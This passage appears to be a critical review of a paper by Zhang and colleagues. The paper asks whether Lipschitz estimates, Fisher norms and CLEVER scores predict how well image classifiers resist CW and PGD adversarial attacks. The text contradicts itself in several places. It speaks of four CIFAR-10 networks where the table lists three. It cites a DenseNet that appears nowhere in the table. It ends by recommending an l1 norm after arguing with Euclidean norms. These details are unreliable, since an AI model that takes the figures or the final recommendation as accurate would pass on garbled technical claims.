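| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 14.3% | 56.0% |
| ResNet18, medical images | 0.57 | 5.95 | 37.1% | 98.9% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 62.1% | 94.8% |
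| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.17 | 1.11 | 95.2% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz estimate and the Fisher norm rank the four networks in the same order. The CW attack gives the same order except that the ResNet18 and the transformer are swapped. This is weak evidence that a small norm means resistance to attack, because two random rankings of four networks would agree at least this well one time in six.

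The success rates probably come from fewer than 100 correctly classified images per row, although the paper describes samples of 500. Both rates for the DenseNet are exact multiples of 1/77, and the other rows fit denominators below 100 in the same way (for ImageNet, 95.24% is 20/21). If so, the difference between the ResNet18 and the transformer under the CW attack is about twice its standard error, so the exchange could be due to chance.

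The PGD results agree less well, with the transformer being the easiest to attack. Zhang and colleagues set these results aside because they had trained the networks against CW. But an attacker can choose an attack that the defender did not train against. In a separate test on a ResNet18, training against CW lowered the Lipschitz estimate by 42% and the Fisher norm by 66%, yet PGD succeeded 87% of the time.

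The Lipschitz estimate fails to predict robustness across datasets. The ResNet18 on ImageNet has the lowest estimate of the three models, yet CW attacks succeed against it most often. The model for medical images has the highest estimate, and CW attacks succeed against it least often. Zhang and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to ImageNet's different data distribution. Two narrower explanations also fit the results.

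Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the margin, the gap between the scores of the predicted class and the next-best class. The ResNet18 has the same Lipschitz estimate, 0.29, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the images are the same size, but the CW attack succeeds 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten, many of them similar, so the margin is probably much smaller. The paper's CLEVER column does not correct for this. As the appendix explains, the column contains only the norm of the margin's gradient. It does not divide the margin by that norm, which would give a distance.

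The other explanation is the size of the images. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR image, but up to 12.2 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph. If the Lipschitz estimates refer to Euclidean length, as the paper's formulas suggest, they allow the output to change by up to 0.29 × 1.74 = 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and by up to 0.17 × 12.2 = 2.1 on ImageNet. The models then rank in the same order as they do under attack. To compare models across datasets, one should therefore divide each image's margin by the l1 norm of the margin's gradient and compare the result with the attacker's limit per pixel value.
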